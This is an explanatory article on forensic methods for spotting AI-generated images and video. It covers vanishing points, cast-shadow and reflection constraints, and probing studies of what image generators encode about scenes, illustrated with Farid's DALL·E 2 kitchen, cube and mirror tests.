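# Lighting and geometric inconsistencies as evidence of AI-generated images and video

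## How light and perspective shape a photograph, and why a generated image can break the rules

A picture has lighting or geometric inconsistencies when it breaks the optical rules that every photograph has to follow. For example, its floor lines may converge on the wrong point, or its shadows may imply two suns. Forensic analysts began looking for these errors in AI-generated images in 2022, after about seventeen years of using them to detect edited photographs.

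In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Hany Farid (2022), a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran one of the first perspective tests on a generated image. He gave DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, the prompt "A photo of a kitchen with a tiled floor". Apart from some odd details on the counter and cabinets, the result passes for a photograph. Farid extended the lines between the floor tiles, and they met where they should, to within a few pixels. The edges of the counter top run alongside the tiles, so they should have met at the same point when extended, but they met somewhere else. All 25 kitchens he generated had this fault.

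### One scene, one camera

The simplest model of a camera, a dark box with a pinhole, helps explain why that is a contradiction. Light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through the hole and lands on a sensor. If the hole is at the origin and X, Y and Z measure distance to the right, upward and straight ahead, a scene point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the sensor. (The formula ignores that the image on a real sensor is upside down.) Because of the division by Z, doubling a point's distance ahead while keeping X and Y fixed halves its distance from the image centre.

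A level camera with an f of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 metres above a tiled floor. Two tile lines run straight ahead, one a metre to the camera's left and the other a metre to its right. At a distance of 2 metres, the lines appear 500 pixels either side of the image centre and 750 pixels below it. At 10 metres, they appear 100 pixels either side and 150 pixels below, and at 100 metres, 10 and 15. Both lines approach the image centre, which is their vanishing point. A vanishing point is where lines that are parallel in the scene meet when extended in the image.

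A counter edge parallel to the tiles, 1.2 metres to the right of the camera and 0.6 metres below it, appears 600 pixels right of the image centre and 300 below it, then 120 and 60, then 12 and 6 as it recedes. It approaches the same vanishing point as the tile lines. If the counter stands at an angle to the tiles, its edges converge at a different point on the horizontal line through the centre, which is the vanishing line of the floor. A level edge stays 0.6 metres below the camera at any distance, so its distance below the image centre still shrinks to zero. The counter edges in Farid's kitchen miss both the point and the line, so no level counter, at any angle, could have produced them in the same photograph as that floor.

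Shadows follow a similar rule. A point on a cast shadow, the object point that cast it and the light source lie on one ray in the scene. A pinhole camera keeps straight lines straight, so the images of all three lie on one line. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, point out that this holds for any shape of object or ground, and for a nearby lamp as well as the sun. If one light casts all the shadows, all these lines must pass through the image of that light. With a flat mirror, the line from an object to its reflection is perpendicular to the glass, so all such lines are parallel in the scene and share a vanishing point.

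Shading concerns brightness rather than position. The brightness of a matte surface depends on how much light the material reflects, the background light, and the angle between the direction of the light source and the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. Two grey balls side by side in the sun should therefore be bright on the same side. Real scenes are more complicated because lenses can bend straight lines slightly and rooms can have several lamps, but these effects also follow physical laws, and an analyst can usually allow for them.

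### How a generator makes a picture

Conventional computer graphics produces consistent lighting and perspective automatically. As Farid explains in *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, a rendering program computes the picture from a model of the scene's geometry, the illumination and a virtual camera. An AI generator instead learns the statistics of photographs.

Diffusion is now the dominant way of doing this, as Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues note in *Shedding Light* (2026). Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, describe the process for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. During training, an encoder compresses a photograph into a smaller grid with four numbers in each cell, the latent z₀. The training procedure then mixes in random noise ε:

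z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step number t rises, α_t falls and noise obscures more of the photograph. The network receives the noisy grid and an encoding of the caption, and predicts the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step (Chen and colleagues used 15 steps). A decoder then turns the clean grid into pixels.

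That loop contains no list of objects, lamp position or focal length. The training error measures how badly the network predicted the noise, and a counter edge that points slightly the wrong way presumably adds very little to it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of models, also work without an explicit scene. Cardenuto, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Age of Synthetic Realities*, describe the method as a contest in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones.

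Video generators apply the same method to a whole clip. The ones that Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* are all latent diffusion models. The encoder compresses a clip instead of a single picture, and the denoising network passes information between frames as well as within them. This gives the network a way to keep a chair in place from one frame to the next, but it still stores no three-dimensional model of the chair. Some newer systems are partial exceptions. *Geometry Forcing* (2025) trains a video generator with guidance on geometry from a separate model that predicts depth and camera position, and Huang and colleagues mention other systems that add an explicit three-dimensional memory.

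### Scene information inside the network

Image generators hold quite a lot of information about scenes, which complicates the explanation that they make errors because they lack a scene model. Researchers detect this information with probes. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that takes a generator's internal activations as input and is trained to predict a physical property of the scene, such as the depth at each pixel. If such a simple model predicts the property well, the information was probably already in the activations.

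Chen and colleagues probed the activations of a version of Stable Diffusion trained without depth data. Their probe outlined the main object in the picture with an average overlap score of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match; on a copy of the network with random weights, the best score was 0.30. They could also read depth from the activations, and most of it had appeared by step 5 of 15, when the image still looks like static to a person. They then altered the activations until the probe placed the object somewhere else, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, and let the denoising continue. The object in the finished picture tended to move to the new place (median overlap 0.69, against 0.46 for a baseline). So the generator uses this information when it composes the image, which the probe alone could not have shown.

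Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) examined lighting more directly in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*. They fed real photographs to Stable Diffusion, extracted its features for pairs of regions, and trained a linear classifier on those features to predict properties such as whether one region is the shadow of the other. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random true pair above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.954 for shadows and 0.996 for which region is farther away, but only 0.86 for whether two surfaces are perpendicular.

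Other generators give similar results. In *Generative Models*, Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023) recovered surface normals, depth, shading and surface colour from both GANs and diffusion models, using small add-on modules and in some cases as few as 250 labelled images. The method failed on one GAN, which also produced poor pictures. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) lightly retrained Google's Nano Banana Pro to output depth and normals as colour-coded images. It slightly outperformed the specialist models, with surface normals off by 18.9 degrees on average, against 19.6 for the best specialist. Huang and colleagues found that the features of the video generator WAN2.1-14B supported better 3D reconstruction of cluttered scenes than those of Fast3R, a network trained entirely for 3D reconstruction.

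Generated images still contain errors in geometry and lighting. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) cite several of these probing studies in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* and conclude that generators cannot fully turn such "understanding" into accurate geometry. Giroux and colleagues tested 16 generators from the past four years and found no improvement over time in how accurately they light an object.

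Precision probably explains part of the gap. An average error of 19 degrees is a leading score on a vision benchmark, but an analyst who extends the edge of a counter across an image of a kitchen works to within a few pixels. Similarly, matching a shadow to the cube that cast it is much easier than putting the shadow's corner exactly on the line from the lamp. The tasks also differ, because Zhan and colleagues gave the network real photographs, in which optics had already put everything in the right place, while a generator has to produce that arrangement from noise. These studies don't settle whether the network's internal version of the scene is slightly wrong, or whether it is sound and the errors arise when the network turns it into pixels.

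### Two kinds of detector

Most automatic detectors use none of this. A signal-based detector is a classifier that searches the pixels for statistical traces, such as noise or texture, without modelling the scene. Cardenuto and colleagues describe work that used the leftover noise in an image to identify which GAN had made it. A physics-based cue is a sign of fakery found by checking the image against the laws of light or perspective, as Farid did with the counter.

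Researchers usually report the performance of either kind as an AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random generated image above a random real one. Suppose a detector gives three generated images the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The first generated image outscores all three real ones, and the other two outscore two each, so the detector ranks seven of the nine possible pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.78. This figure can make a detector seem more useful than it is. To avoid flagging any of the three real photographs, an analyst must set the threshold above 0.7, which catches only one of the three generated images.

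Signal-based detectors can do extremely well on images like those they were trained on. Sarkar and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on indoor pictures from one generator, Kandinsky-v3, and it reached an AUC of 0.99 on other pictures of the same kind. A version for both indoor and outdoor scenes, tested on recent images from three generators absent from its training, scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.72. The last score is worrying because a detector of this sort may have learned features specific to particular generators, and nobody can be sure in advance which new generators will share them.

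### From edited photographs to generated ones

Physics-based methods for detecting fakes are older than AI image generators. Johnson and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in light*, showed how to estimate the direction of a light source from a single image. They wanted to detect composites, such as a picture of two people taken from separate photographs, because a forger finds it hard to match the lighting of the originals. Later versions handled more complicated lighting, and Kee and colleagues added a test for shadows in 2013. The test can also clear a photograph of suspicion. When they ran it on a 1969 moon-landing photograph popular with conspiracy theorists, they found its shadows consistent with a single light.

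In 2022 Farid applied these methods to images from DALL·E 2 because the generator lacks a model of the scene. He examined perspective, shadows and reflections first, and then shading in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*. Each piece of a composite is a real photograph that obeys optics on its own, so the inconsistencies arise between pieces. A generated image has no such pieces, so its errors could in principle have appeared anywhere.

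Farid nevertheless found much the same pattern for structures and shadows. The tiled floor in the kitchen was consistent in itself, but the counter didn't match it. The image therefore has local consistency (agreement within one object or surface) but lacks global consistency (agreement across the whole image). An analyst needs at least two things in the picture to check for global consistency, so a lone face against a blank wall offers very little to compare.

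### What analysts hope for from physics-based cues

The method has three hoped-for advantages, all of which need testing on generated images. One is that shadows and lighting remain usable as cues after an image is compressed or shrunk, as Kee and colleagues argue. This is plausible because compression that removes fine noise barely moves the tip of a shadow, but an analyst still has to be able to find the tip.

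A court can also follow the reasoning. In *Digital Forensics*, a 2008 Scientific American article, Farid described his work for courts and police, including testimony in a 2006 Ohio trial where the defence suggested that the images in question might not be real. A jury can check lines on an enlarged print with a ruler, but it has no similar way to check a classifier's score. However, a person chose where to draw those lines, and the same article reports that at least one federal judge doubted whether even expert witnesses could tell real images from computer-generated ones.

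Every camera obeys the same optics, but different kinds of generator can break different optical rules, so a cue that exposes one kind may not expose another. When Farid compared the lighting on generated and real faces, the lighting on faces from diffusion models deviated noticeably, while the lighting on faces from GANs was nearly indistinguishable from that in photographs. An image that breaks none of these rules may still be fake, since Farid warns in *From the darkroom to generative AI* that forensic analysis cannot tell a flawless fake from a real photograph.

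## Vanishing points

Perspective is the simplest of these rules to test, because an analyst needs only straight edges in the picture and enough room around it to extend them.

### Why parallel lines meet

Suppose a line in the scene starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c), so that after t steps it reaches (X₀ + ta, Y₀ + tb, Z₀ + tc). The projection formula puts that point in the image at

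x = f(X₀ + ta)/(Z₀ + tc), y = f(Y₀ + tb)/(Z₀ + tc)

As t grows, the image point approaches (fa/c, fb/c), which doesn't depend on the starting point. The images of all lines with the same direction therefore approach the same point, wherever the lines are in the scene. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the same argument in *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints*.

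With the tiled-floor example's focal length of 1,000 pixels, level lines running 45 degrees to the right (a = c) vanish 1,000 pixels to the right of the image centre, which may be well outside the frame. But parallel lines with c = 0 never get farther from the sensor, so they stay parallel in the image, and analysts treat their vanishing point as lying at infinity.

Planes have a similar rule. If (k, l, m) is the direction perpendicular to a plane, the direction (a, b, c) of every line in the plane satisfies ka + lb + mc = 0. Multiplying by f/c gives kx + ly + mf = 0, where (x, y) is the line's vanishing point. This equation describes a straight line in the image that depends on the plane's tilt relative to the camera but not on its height, so a floor and a table top share it.

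Farid puts these results into four rules:

- Parallel lines on one plane meet at a vanishing point, if they recede from the camera.
- Parallel lines on parallel planes meet at the same vanishing point.
- The vanishing points of all lines on one plane, whatever their directions, lie on one vanishing line.
- The vanishing points of all lines on parallel planes lie on that same vanishing line.

The rules about parallel planes are especially useful in forensics because they let an analyst compare objects that don't touch, such as a counter and the floor beneath it.

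### Estimating the point

Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, so it takes a third to test anything. But three lines drawn on a genuine photograph will rarely cross at exactly one point either, because nobody places the endpoints perfectly. Farid therefore looks for the point v that is closest to all the lines, by minimising

E(v) = Σᵢ [nᵢᵀ(v − pᵢ)]²

Here pᵢ is any point on line i, and nᵢ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to that line. The product nᵢᵀ(v − pᵢ) is the perpendicular distance from v to the line, with a sign for the side v is on. Squaring removes the sign and makes large misses count for more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

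v = (Σᵢ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ

Each nᵢnᵢᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix that keeps only the part of a displacement perpendicular to line i, since moving along a line doesn't change the distance to it. The right-hand sum combines the positions of the lines, and multiplying it by the inverse gives a single point. The inverse exists unless all the lines are parallel.

For example, line A passes through (0, 0) and (200, 50), and line B through (0, 300) and (200, 200), in pixels. They meet at (400, 100). Line C, supposedly parallel to both in the scene, passes through (0, 200) and (200, 160). At x = 400 it is at y = 120, so it misses the meeting point by about 20 pixels.

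Fitting all three lines with the formula gives a vanishing point of about (405, 106), which is 5 pixels from A, 8 from B and 12 from C. The fit spreads the error across the lines, so C looks less wrong than it did before. Three lines are also too few to identify the stray. A and C cross at (444, 111), and B misses that point by about 30 pixels, so B could be the stray instead. It is safer to fit the vanishing point to undisputed lines, such as a floor's tile edges, and then measure how far the questioned edge misses it.

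Results from an automatic vanishing-point detector suggest how easily a stray edge can go unnoticed. Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2025), in *ControlVP*, collected generated street scenes in which some building outline missed its vanishing point, in order to test a tool for repairing them. The detector, working on the whole picture, still found a vanishing point within 3 degrees of the intended one in 61% of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 70% for FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model. Presumably enough of the other edges converged correctly to outvote the bad one. (These percentages don't show how often either model makes such errors, because the researchers picked images that had them.)

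### How far to trust a drawn line

The significance of C's 20-pixel miss depends on the length of the drawn segment. Suppose the analyst placed the end at x = 0 correctly but the other end one pixel too high or low. At x = 400, the extended line would be off by 2 pixels if the segment is 200 pixels wide, but by 20 pixels if it is only 20 pixels wide.

The analyst could have produced C's miss by accident only by misplacing the end at x = 200 by 10 pixels, which is hard to do on a sharp edge. On a segment 20 pixels wide, an error of one pixel would produce the same miss. An analyst should therefore trace the longest edges available and conclude nothing from a short edge whose vanishing point is far away.

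Iuliani, Fanfani and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability assessment of principal point estimates for forensic applications*, measured how much people differ when they draw such lines. They asked 25 people to mark edges in 12 photographs of buildings and interiors, three edges for each of three perpendicular directions. Each set of edges gives three vanishing points, which form a triangle. The altitudes of that triangle cross at the principal point, where the camera's optical axis meets the image. In an uncropped photograph, this point is close to the centre.

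The researchers grouped the photographs by the angles at which the marked lines crossed. For each photograph, they found the widest crossing angle at each of the three vanishing points and used the smallest of these. When that angle was below 1.5 degrees, the estimates had a horizontal standard deviation of 436 pixels, which makes them useless. The standard deviation was 39 pixels for angles between 1.5 and 4 degrees, and 30 pixels for angles above 4 degrees.

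Drawing more lines along closely spaced edges doesn't help much, and a few widely spaced edges work better. In a simulation with lines 200 pixels long and half a pixel of random error, two lines per vanishing point crossing at 5 degrees gave an error of 18.6 pixels. Using five lines reduced the error to 17.0 pixels, while using two lines that crossed at 20 degrees reduced it to 6.0.

These figures are for the principal point and don't directly measure the error in a single vanishing point, but an analyst can work that out for any given picture. Fanfani, Iuliani and colleagues (2020), in *A vision-based fully automated approach to robust image cropping detection*, shifted one end of each line by a random amount, typically 0.3 pixels, recalculated the principal point, and repeated this 1,000 times. In one genuine photograph with nearly parallel verticals, the results were scattered far to the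 left and right of the true position. The same procedure would work for a disputed counter top. If the possible vanishing points for the counter overlap those for the floor, the picture has not failed the test.

Many pictures can't be used for the calculation. Fanfani and colleagues' program rejects a picture if its three vanishing points form a triangle with an angle above 90 degrees, which perpendicular directions cannot produce, or if the principal point is implausibly far from the centre. In one test it rejected 30% to 47% of the pictures in three collections of man-made scenes, and 98% of the natural scenes.

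### The DALL·E 2 kitchens

A tiled floor has two sets of parallel lines, whose two vanishing points determine the floor's vanishing line. Farid could therefore test the counters in his 25 kitchen images even if they stood at an angle to the tiles. The tile lines were consistent to within a few pixels, but the counters were inconsistent with the floor every time. The test makes only the reasonable assumption that the counters are level.

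Still, this 2022 result covers one generator and one prompt, though Farid reports that other prompts gave similar results. He didn't run the same procedure on a matched set of real kitchen photographs, so the test has no false-alarm rate. He also doesn't report how far the counters missed the vanishing point. Random errors in drawing the lines probably don't explain 25 failures out of 25, but a systematic problem could affect every picture. For example, counter edges might usually be too short to extend reliably, and measuring real kitchens would have shown whether they are.

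Rückerl (2026), in *The Camera Inside the Editor*, provides a control of this kind for a newer system. Rückerl gave Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open model that edits existing pictures, computer-rendered views from 120 known camera settings and asked it to cover the floor with a checkerboard. The same scenes rendered with a true checkerboard showed how much error came from the measuring program itself. The painted tile edges missed their vanishing points by a median of 0.26 degrees, against 0.11 for the true board. At a distance of 400 pixels, 0.26 degrees is about 2 pixels. (The program counted only edges that pointed within 1.5 degrees of the vanishing point, so it ignored the worst ones.)

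So the painted floor is about as consistent in itself as Farid's tiles were. The next thing to check is whether it fits the room. The line through the board's two vanishing points is its horizon, and the slope of that line shows how far the camera was rolled to one side. The focal length follows from

f² = −(v₁ − p) · (v₂ − p)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two vanishing points and p is the principal point. The formula holds because the two sets of tile edges are at right angles in the scene.

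By these measures, the editor often painted a floor that didn't match the camera that had produced the picture. When the camera was rolled by 12 degrees, the floor matched a roll of about 8.5 degrees, and when the lens was 85 mm, it matched one of about 58 mm. On real photographs taken at 240 mm, the floor matched a lens of about 106 mm. This resembles the fault in the kitchens, where the floor is locally consistent but doesn't fit the same camera as its surroundings. An analyst would find much less in an ordinary snapshot, because the editor was accurate for level cameras and for lenses up to about 40 mm. Rückerl also tested additions to existing pictures, which is easier in one respect because the editor has a correct room to follow.

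### Innocent explanations

A genuine photograph can also fail the vanishing-point test. Farid attributes small deviations to imprecise drawing or slight lens distortion and regards large ones as likely physical inconsistencies. He sets no threshold between them, so the analyst has to rule out the ordinary causes for each picture.

Cheap lenses can turn straight lines into curves, according to American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (2017), and a curved edge has no single direction along which to extend it. Farid, in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, notes that an analyst may need to remove the distortion first. A lens distorts the whole frame in one consistent pattern, usually bending lines more near the borders than in the middle, so a single correction should straighten every edge that is straight in the scene. If the correction straightens the other edges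 but one still misses the vanishing point, the lens isn't the cause. Curved lines can also come from an image generator. Upadhyay and colleagues found them in the output of Stable Diffusion 2, which had particular trouble with windows, corners and dense rows of parallel lines.

It is harder to be sure that the lines were parallel in the actual scene. Walls lean, builders fit counters at odd angles, and a street that climbs a hill has a different vanishing line from the level ground around it. Okumura and colleagues call parallelism "fundamentally underdetermined from a single image", so their tool asks the user to specify it. An analyst can reduce the risk of error by using edges that almost have to be parallel, such as the two long sides of one window frame or the joints in a tiled floor. If the place exists, another photograph of it may show whether the lines are parallel.

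Cropping a picture does not affect whether its lines converge, because it leaves every remaining line where it was. But it moves the image centre away from the principal point, which can cause errors in any calculation that assumes the two are the same, including the focal-length formula above if the analyst takes the centre as p. Lines also stay straight and still converge when a picture is stretched in one direction, but right angles in the scene no longer give the correct focal length.

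Fanfani and colleagues used the shift in the principal point to detect cropping, and their results help show whether physical cues survive compression. On low-quality JPEGs of buildings, a signal-based cropping detector had a perfect AUC of 1.00. After Facebook recompressed the pictures, its AUC fell to around 0.5, which is no better than chance. The geometric method's performance didn't drop, but it was much weaker to begin with. For the same files, its AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 before Facebook and from 0.66 to 0.84 after, depending on how much of the picture was missing.

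Vanishing points are harder to interpret in stitched images, because panorama software joins frames that face in different directions and often wraps them onto a cylinder, which bends straight lines. If the photographer also moved between frames, no single viewpoint fits the whole image. Parallel lines within each original frame should still converge consistently, so any inconsistency should begin at a seam. Stitching therefore wouldn't explain an inconsistency between a counter and a floor that both lie within one frame.

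Once the analyst has excluded these causes, a failed test indicates that the picture is not a single unaltered photograph. It doesn't show that AI made the picture, because an ordinary composite can fail in the same way. A composite can also pass. Iuliani and colleagues pasted a police cabin into a photograph of a palace, and their edges shared a vanishing point in one direction. The researchers could detect the forgery only by using all three directions, which gave the cabin and the palace principal points that were far apart.

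## Cast shadows and mirror reflections

Many pictures without a tiled floor have shadows or mirrors, which an analyst can test in much the same way. The analyst draws a line from each shadow through the object that cast it, or from each object to its reflection, and checks whether the lines meet at one point.

### Why shadow lines meet at the light

A patch of ground is in shadow when something blocks the straight path from it to the light. At the corner of a box's shadow, a corner of the box only just blocks that path. The shadow corner, the box corner and the light therefore lie on one straight line, both in the scene and in the image. The line in the image is a shadow constraint, because it limits where the light can be.

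The shape of the surface under the shadow doesn't matter, since each line is drawn from a single point on it. In *Photo Forensics*, Farid (2015) describes a street sign whose shadow falls partly on the front of a building. A line from a point on that part of the shadow through the matching point on the sign still leads to the sun.

Shadow lines meet at a single point in the image whether the light is near or distant. A desk lamp's rays spread out from one place, and the shadow lines meet at the image of that place. The sun's rays are practically parallel, so they share a vanishing point, which is the image of the sun. An analyst can't tell from the meeting point which kind of light it was because, as Kee and colleagues note, infinitely many positions in the scene project to the same point in the image.

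### Lights behind the camera or beside it

The camera from the tiled-floor example (1.5 metres above the ground, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels) faces a one-metre-tall post 10 metres straight ahead. The top of the post appears at (0, −50), measured in pixels to the right of and above the image centre.

Suppose the sun is in front of the camera in the direction (1, 1, 2), one unit to the right and one up for every two ahead. The tip of the shadow lands a metre to the left of the post and two metres nearer the camera, and appears at (−125, −188). A line from the tip through the top of the post continues up to the sun's image at (500, 500), which is probably outside the frame.

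If the sun is behind the camera, in the direction (1, 1, −2), the shadow falls away from the camera and its tip appears at (−83, −125). The projection formula now gives (−500, −500) for the sun. This point is on the line through the tip and the top of the post, but an analyst has to follow the line the other way, from the post down through the shadow. Every other shadow line in the picture passes through the same point, which is opposite the sun, where the camera's own shadow would fall. The lines can therefore meet below the bottom of the frame in a genuine photograph, and Farid warns analysts not to take this as evidence of forgery.

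With the sun directly to one side, in the direction (1, 1, 0), the formula divides by zero, and the shadow lines of all the posts in the scene are parallel in the image. Farid's 2022 paper describes this as the case of a light directly above or below the camera. Kee and colleagues explain more precisely that it happens whenever the direction from the camera to the light is parallel to the sensor, so a lamp at the camera's own height can also cause it.

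An image passes if any one of these cases fits all its shadow lines. Different cases can't apply to different objects, because a single light can't be both in front of the camera and behind it.

### Wedges for uncertain matches

The top of a thin post clearly matches the tip of its shadow. It is much harder to tell which point on a long roof edge cast a particular point of its shadow, and with a tree or a crumpled coat it may be impossible. Kee and colleagues therefore replace the single line with a wedge. The analyst marks a point in the shadow and draws two lines from it that comfortably enclose everything that could have cast that point. "We know that the line would have to be in that wedge somewhere," O'Brien told Inside Science. The wedge continues past the object and beyond the edge of the picture, and the image of the light must be inside it.

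Analysts also use attached shadows, the dark sides of objects that block their own light, such as the far side of a ball or a fold in a shirt. The boundary between the lit and dark sides only roughly indicates where the light is. An analyst draws a line along the boundary at one point, and the light can be anywhere on the bright side of that line.

Each boundary line becomes an inequality. If p is a point on the line, n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it and pointing to the permitted side, and x is the unknown image position of the light, then

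n · (x − p) ≥ 0

An attached shadow gives one such inequality and a wedge gives two. To find out whether any x satisfies all of them, Kee and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under conditions of this kind. They give each inequality an allowance sᵢ and solve

minimise s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ, subject to nᵢ · (x − pᵢ) ≥ −sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

The allowance is the distance in pixels by which x may be on the wrong side of line i. If the smallest possible total of the allowances is zero, some position of the light satisfies every constraint. The program then reverses all the vectors n, so that every wedge points the opposite way from its shadow point, and solves the problem again for a light behind the camera. The image fails only if the smallest total is above zero in both cases.

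A light whose image is at infinity needs no special treatment, because wedges that enclose parallel lines widen with distance and so overlap at finite points in the image plane as well as at infinity.

### An example with three posts

Three thick posts, A, B and C, stand in a row with their shadows falling towards the camera. The analyst can't tell which part of each flat top cast the tip of the shadow, so each post's wedge starts at the shadow tip and its sides pass through the two ends of the top. Positions are in pixels to the right of and above the tip of A's shadow.

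| Post | Shadow tip | Ends of the post's top | Where the light (x, y) can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (20, 100) and (40, 100) | 0.2y ≤ x ≤ 0.4y |
| B | (200, 0) | (160, 100) and (180, 100) | 200 − 0.4y ≤ x ≤ 200 − 0.2y |
| C | (400, 0) | (300, 100) and (320, 100) | 400 − y ≤ x ≤ 400 − 0.8y |

At a height of y = 350, A allows x from 70 to 140, B from 60 to 130, and C from 50 to 120. A light at (100, 350) satisfies all three, so the shadows are consistent.

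If a forger turns C's shadow so that its tip is at (340, 0), C's condition becomes 340 − 0.4y ≤ x ≤ 340 − 0.2y, so x + 0.4y must be at least 340. But A requires x to be at least 0.2y and B requires it to be at most 200 − 0.2y, so y can't exceed 500. Under B's condition, x + 0.4y is then at most 300, so no light position in front of the camera satisfies all three conditions. The image still fails if the wedges are reversed, because A's then lies entirely to the left of x = 0 and B's entirely to the right of x = 200.

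The calculation doesn't show which shadow is forged. The smallest total allowance puts the light at about (113, 567), which satisfies A and C but misses B's wedge by 26 pixels, even though B's shadow is genuine. Any two of the three wedges overlap, so the contradiction appears only when the analyst combines all three.

To narrow down the cause of a conflict in a real picture, Kee and colleagues start with two randomly chosen constraints and add others until they conflict. They repeat this many times and keep the smallest conflicting set. If only one shadow is forged, every conflicting set must include it, so having more genuine shadows to compare would eventually reveal which one it is.

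A smaller change would have escaped detection. If the forger had moved C's tip by only 40 pixels, to (360, 0), a light at (100, 450) would still be consistent with all three posts.

### Fakes that pass

Wide wedges make an analyst's small errors less likely to cause a genuine photograph to fail the test, but they also allow some forgeries to pass. Kee and colleagues measured this on a computer-generated scene with dozens of shadows. A randomly placed light satisfied a single constraint with a median probability of 0.73, so one shadow gives an analyst very little information. The probability was 0.25 for three constraints, 0.10 for five and 0.01 for twenty.

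They then simulated about a million composites in which one light lit some objects and a different light lit the rest. With 10 constraints, the two lighting directions had to differ by 100 degrees in the image before the method caught 80% of the fakes. The required difference fell to 35 degrees with 20 constraints and 10 degrees with 50. The method never rejected a consistent scene, but this is a best case, because in real photographs an analyst can draw a wedge that misses the true match. After an hour's training, five people new to the method tried it on a fake photograph. All five detected the fake, but one had used an invalid constraint.

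This method cannot detect some forgeries, no matter how carefully the analyst works. In one test picture, Kee and colleagues distorted a toy robot's shadow by moving each point along the line from the light, so every line still led back to the light. In another, they rotated an apple without changing its shadow, and the wedge around the apple was wide enough to hide the change.

A common region therefore shows only that a single light could have produced the marked shadows. The moon-landing photograph passed with 11 constraints, but a studio set with a single lamp or a computer-rendered scene would also pass. A forger could also run the test and correct the shadows until they pass.

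*Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2014) adds constraints from the shading on objects to the same linear program, so a forger has to get the brightness right as well as the position of the shadows.

### Lines between an object and its reflection

An object in front of a flat mirror appears to have a twin behind the glass. According to American Scientist, light from the object reaches the camera as if it came from this twin, which is the same size and the same distance from the mirror. A line from any point on the object to the matching point on the twin therefore crosses the mirror at a right angle.

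The algebra is short. If the mirror is the plane n · X = d, where n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the glass, a point P has its twin at

P′ = P − 2(n · P − d)n

The line from any point P to its reflection P′ is parallel to the mirror's normal, n. All such lines are therefore parallel to each other in the scene, and their images share a vanishing point that depends only on the direction the mirror faces.

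For example, a mirror on a wall stands at 45 degrees to the line of sight, in the plane X + Z = 5 (in metres). A point at (0.5, 0.25, 2) has its reflection at (3, 0.25, 4.5). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, they appear in the image at (250, 125) and (667, 56). Another point and its reflection appear at (−200, −200) and (455, −91). Extended to the right, the line joining each point to its reflection reaches (1000, 0). If an object's reflection is in the wrong place, the line joining them will usually miss that point.

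The camera also has a reflection behind the glass, and the line from the camera to that reflection points along n. The lines joining objects to their reflections therefore meet in the image where the camera's own reflection appears, or would appear if the mirror were large enough. When someone photographs a mirror straight on, the lines should meet at the reflected lens. If the mirror is parallel to the line of sight, the lines are parallel in the image, as with a level camera above a polished table, where each line runs straight down from an object to its reflection.

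O'Brien and Farid (2012), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections*, turned this rule into a forensic test. The analyst matches points on an object with points on its reflection and needs to know very little else about the scene. They report that resizing, colour changes and lossy compression have little effect on the result.

An analyst can also use a rectangular mirror to find an image's principal point, as American Scientist explains. The mirror's edges run in two perpendicular directions, and the lines connecting objects to their reflections give a third. The analyst can then compare this principal point with one calculated from the rest of the room.

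Shadows should also be consistent with the mirror. In the image, lines from points on the reflected shadows through the matching points on the reflected objects should meet at the light's reflection. The line joining the light to its reflection should pass through the same vanishing point as the lines joining other points to their reflections.

### Cubes and a toy dinosaur

Farid applied both tests to DALL·E 2 in 2022. For shadows, he used the prompt "three cubes on a sidewalk photographed on a sunny day". The sharp corners of cubes are easy to match with the corners of their shadows. In all 25 sunny images he analysed, the shadow lines were inconsistent with a single light, although the shadows look convincing at first glance. The generator had evidently learned how weather affects shadows, since the cubes cast none when Farid asked for a cloudy day.

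Some errors were visible without any drawing, such as a shadow that had the wrong shape for its cube or lay some distance from it. In most of the images, though, one cube's shadow was inconsistent with another's.

A sunlit outdoor scene suits the test because there is normally no second light to explain a conflict. As with the kitchens, though, Farid doesn't report how far the lines missed or how often real photographs fail the same procedure.

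The reflections were much worse. Farid generated 25 images from the prompt "a photo of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror", and in all but three the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. He analysed two of the more plausible images, and in both, the lines from points on the toy to their reflections didn't meet at a single point. Prompts with other objects and mirrors gave similar results. Some vanity mirrors are curved for magnification, so lines that don't meet are slightly weaker evidence with a vanity mirror than with a wall mirror, but curvature wouldn't explain a reflection that plainly belongs to a different scene.

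In another DALL·E 2 image, which Farid published in his series on photo forensics, the shadow lines don't meet, some reflections are missing or don't match their objects, and the shadows inside the mirror point in exactly the wrong direction.

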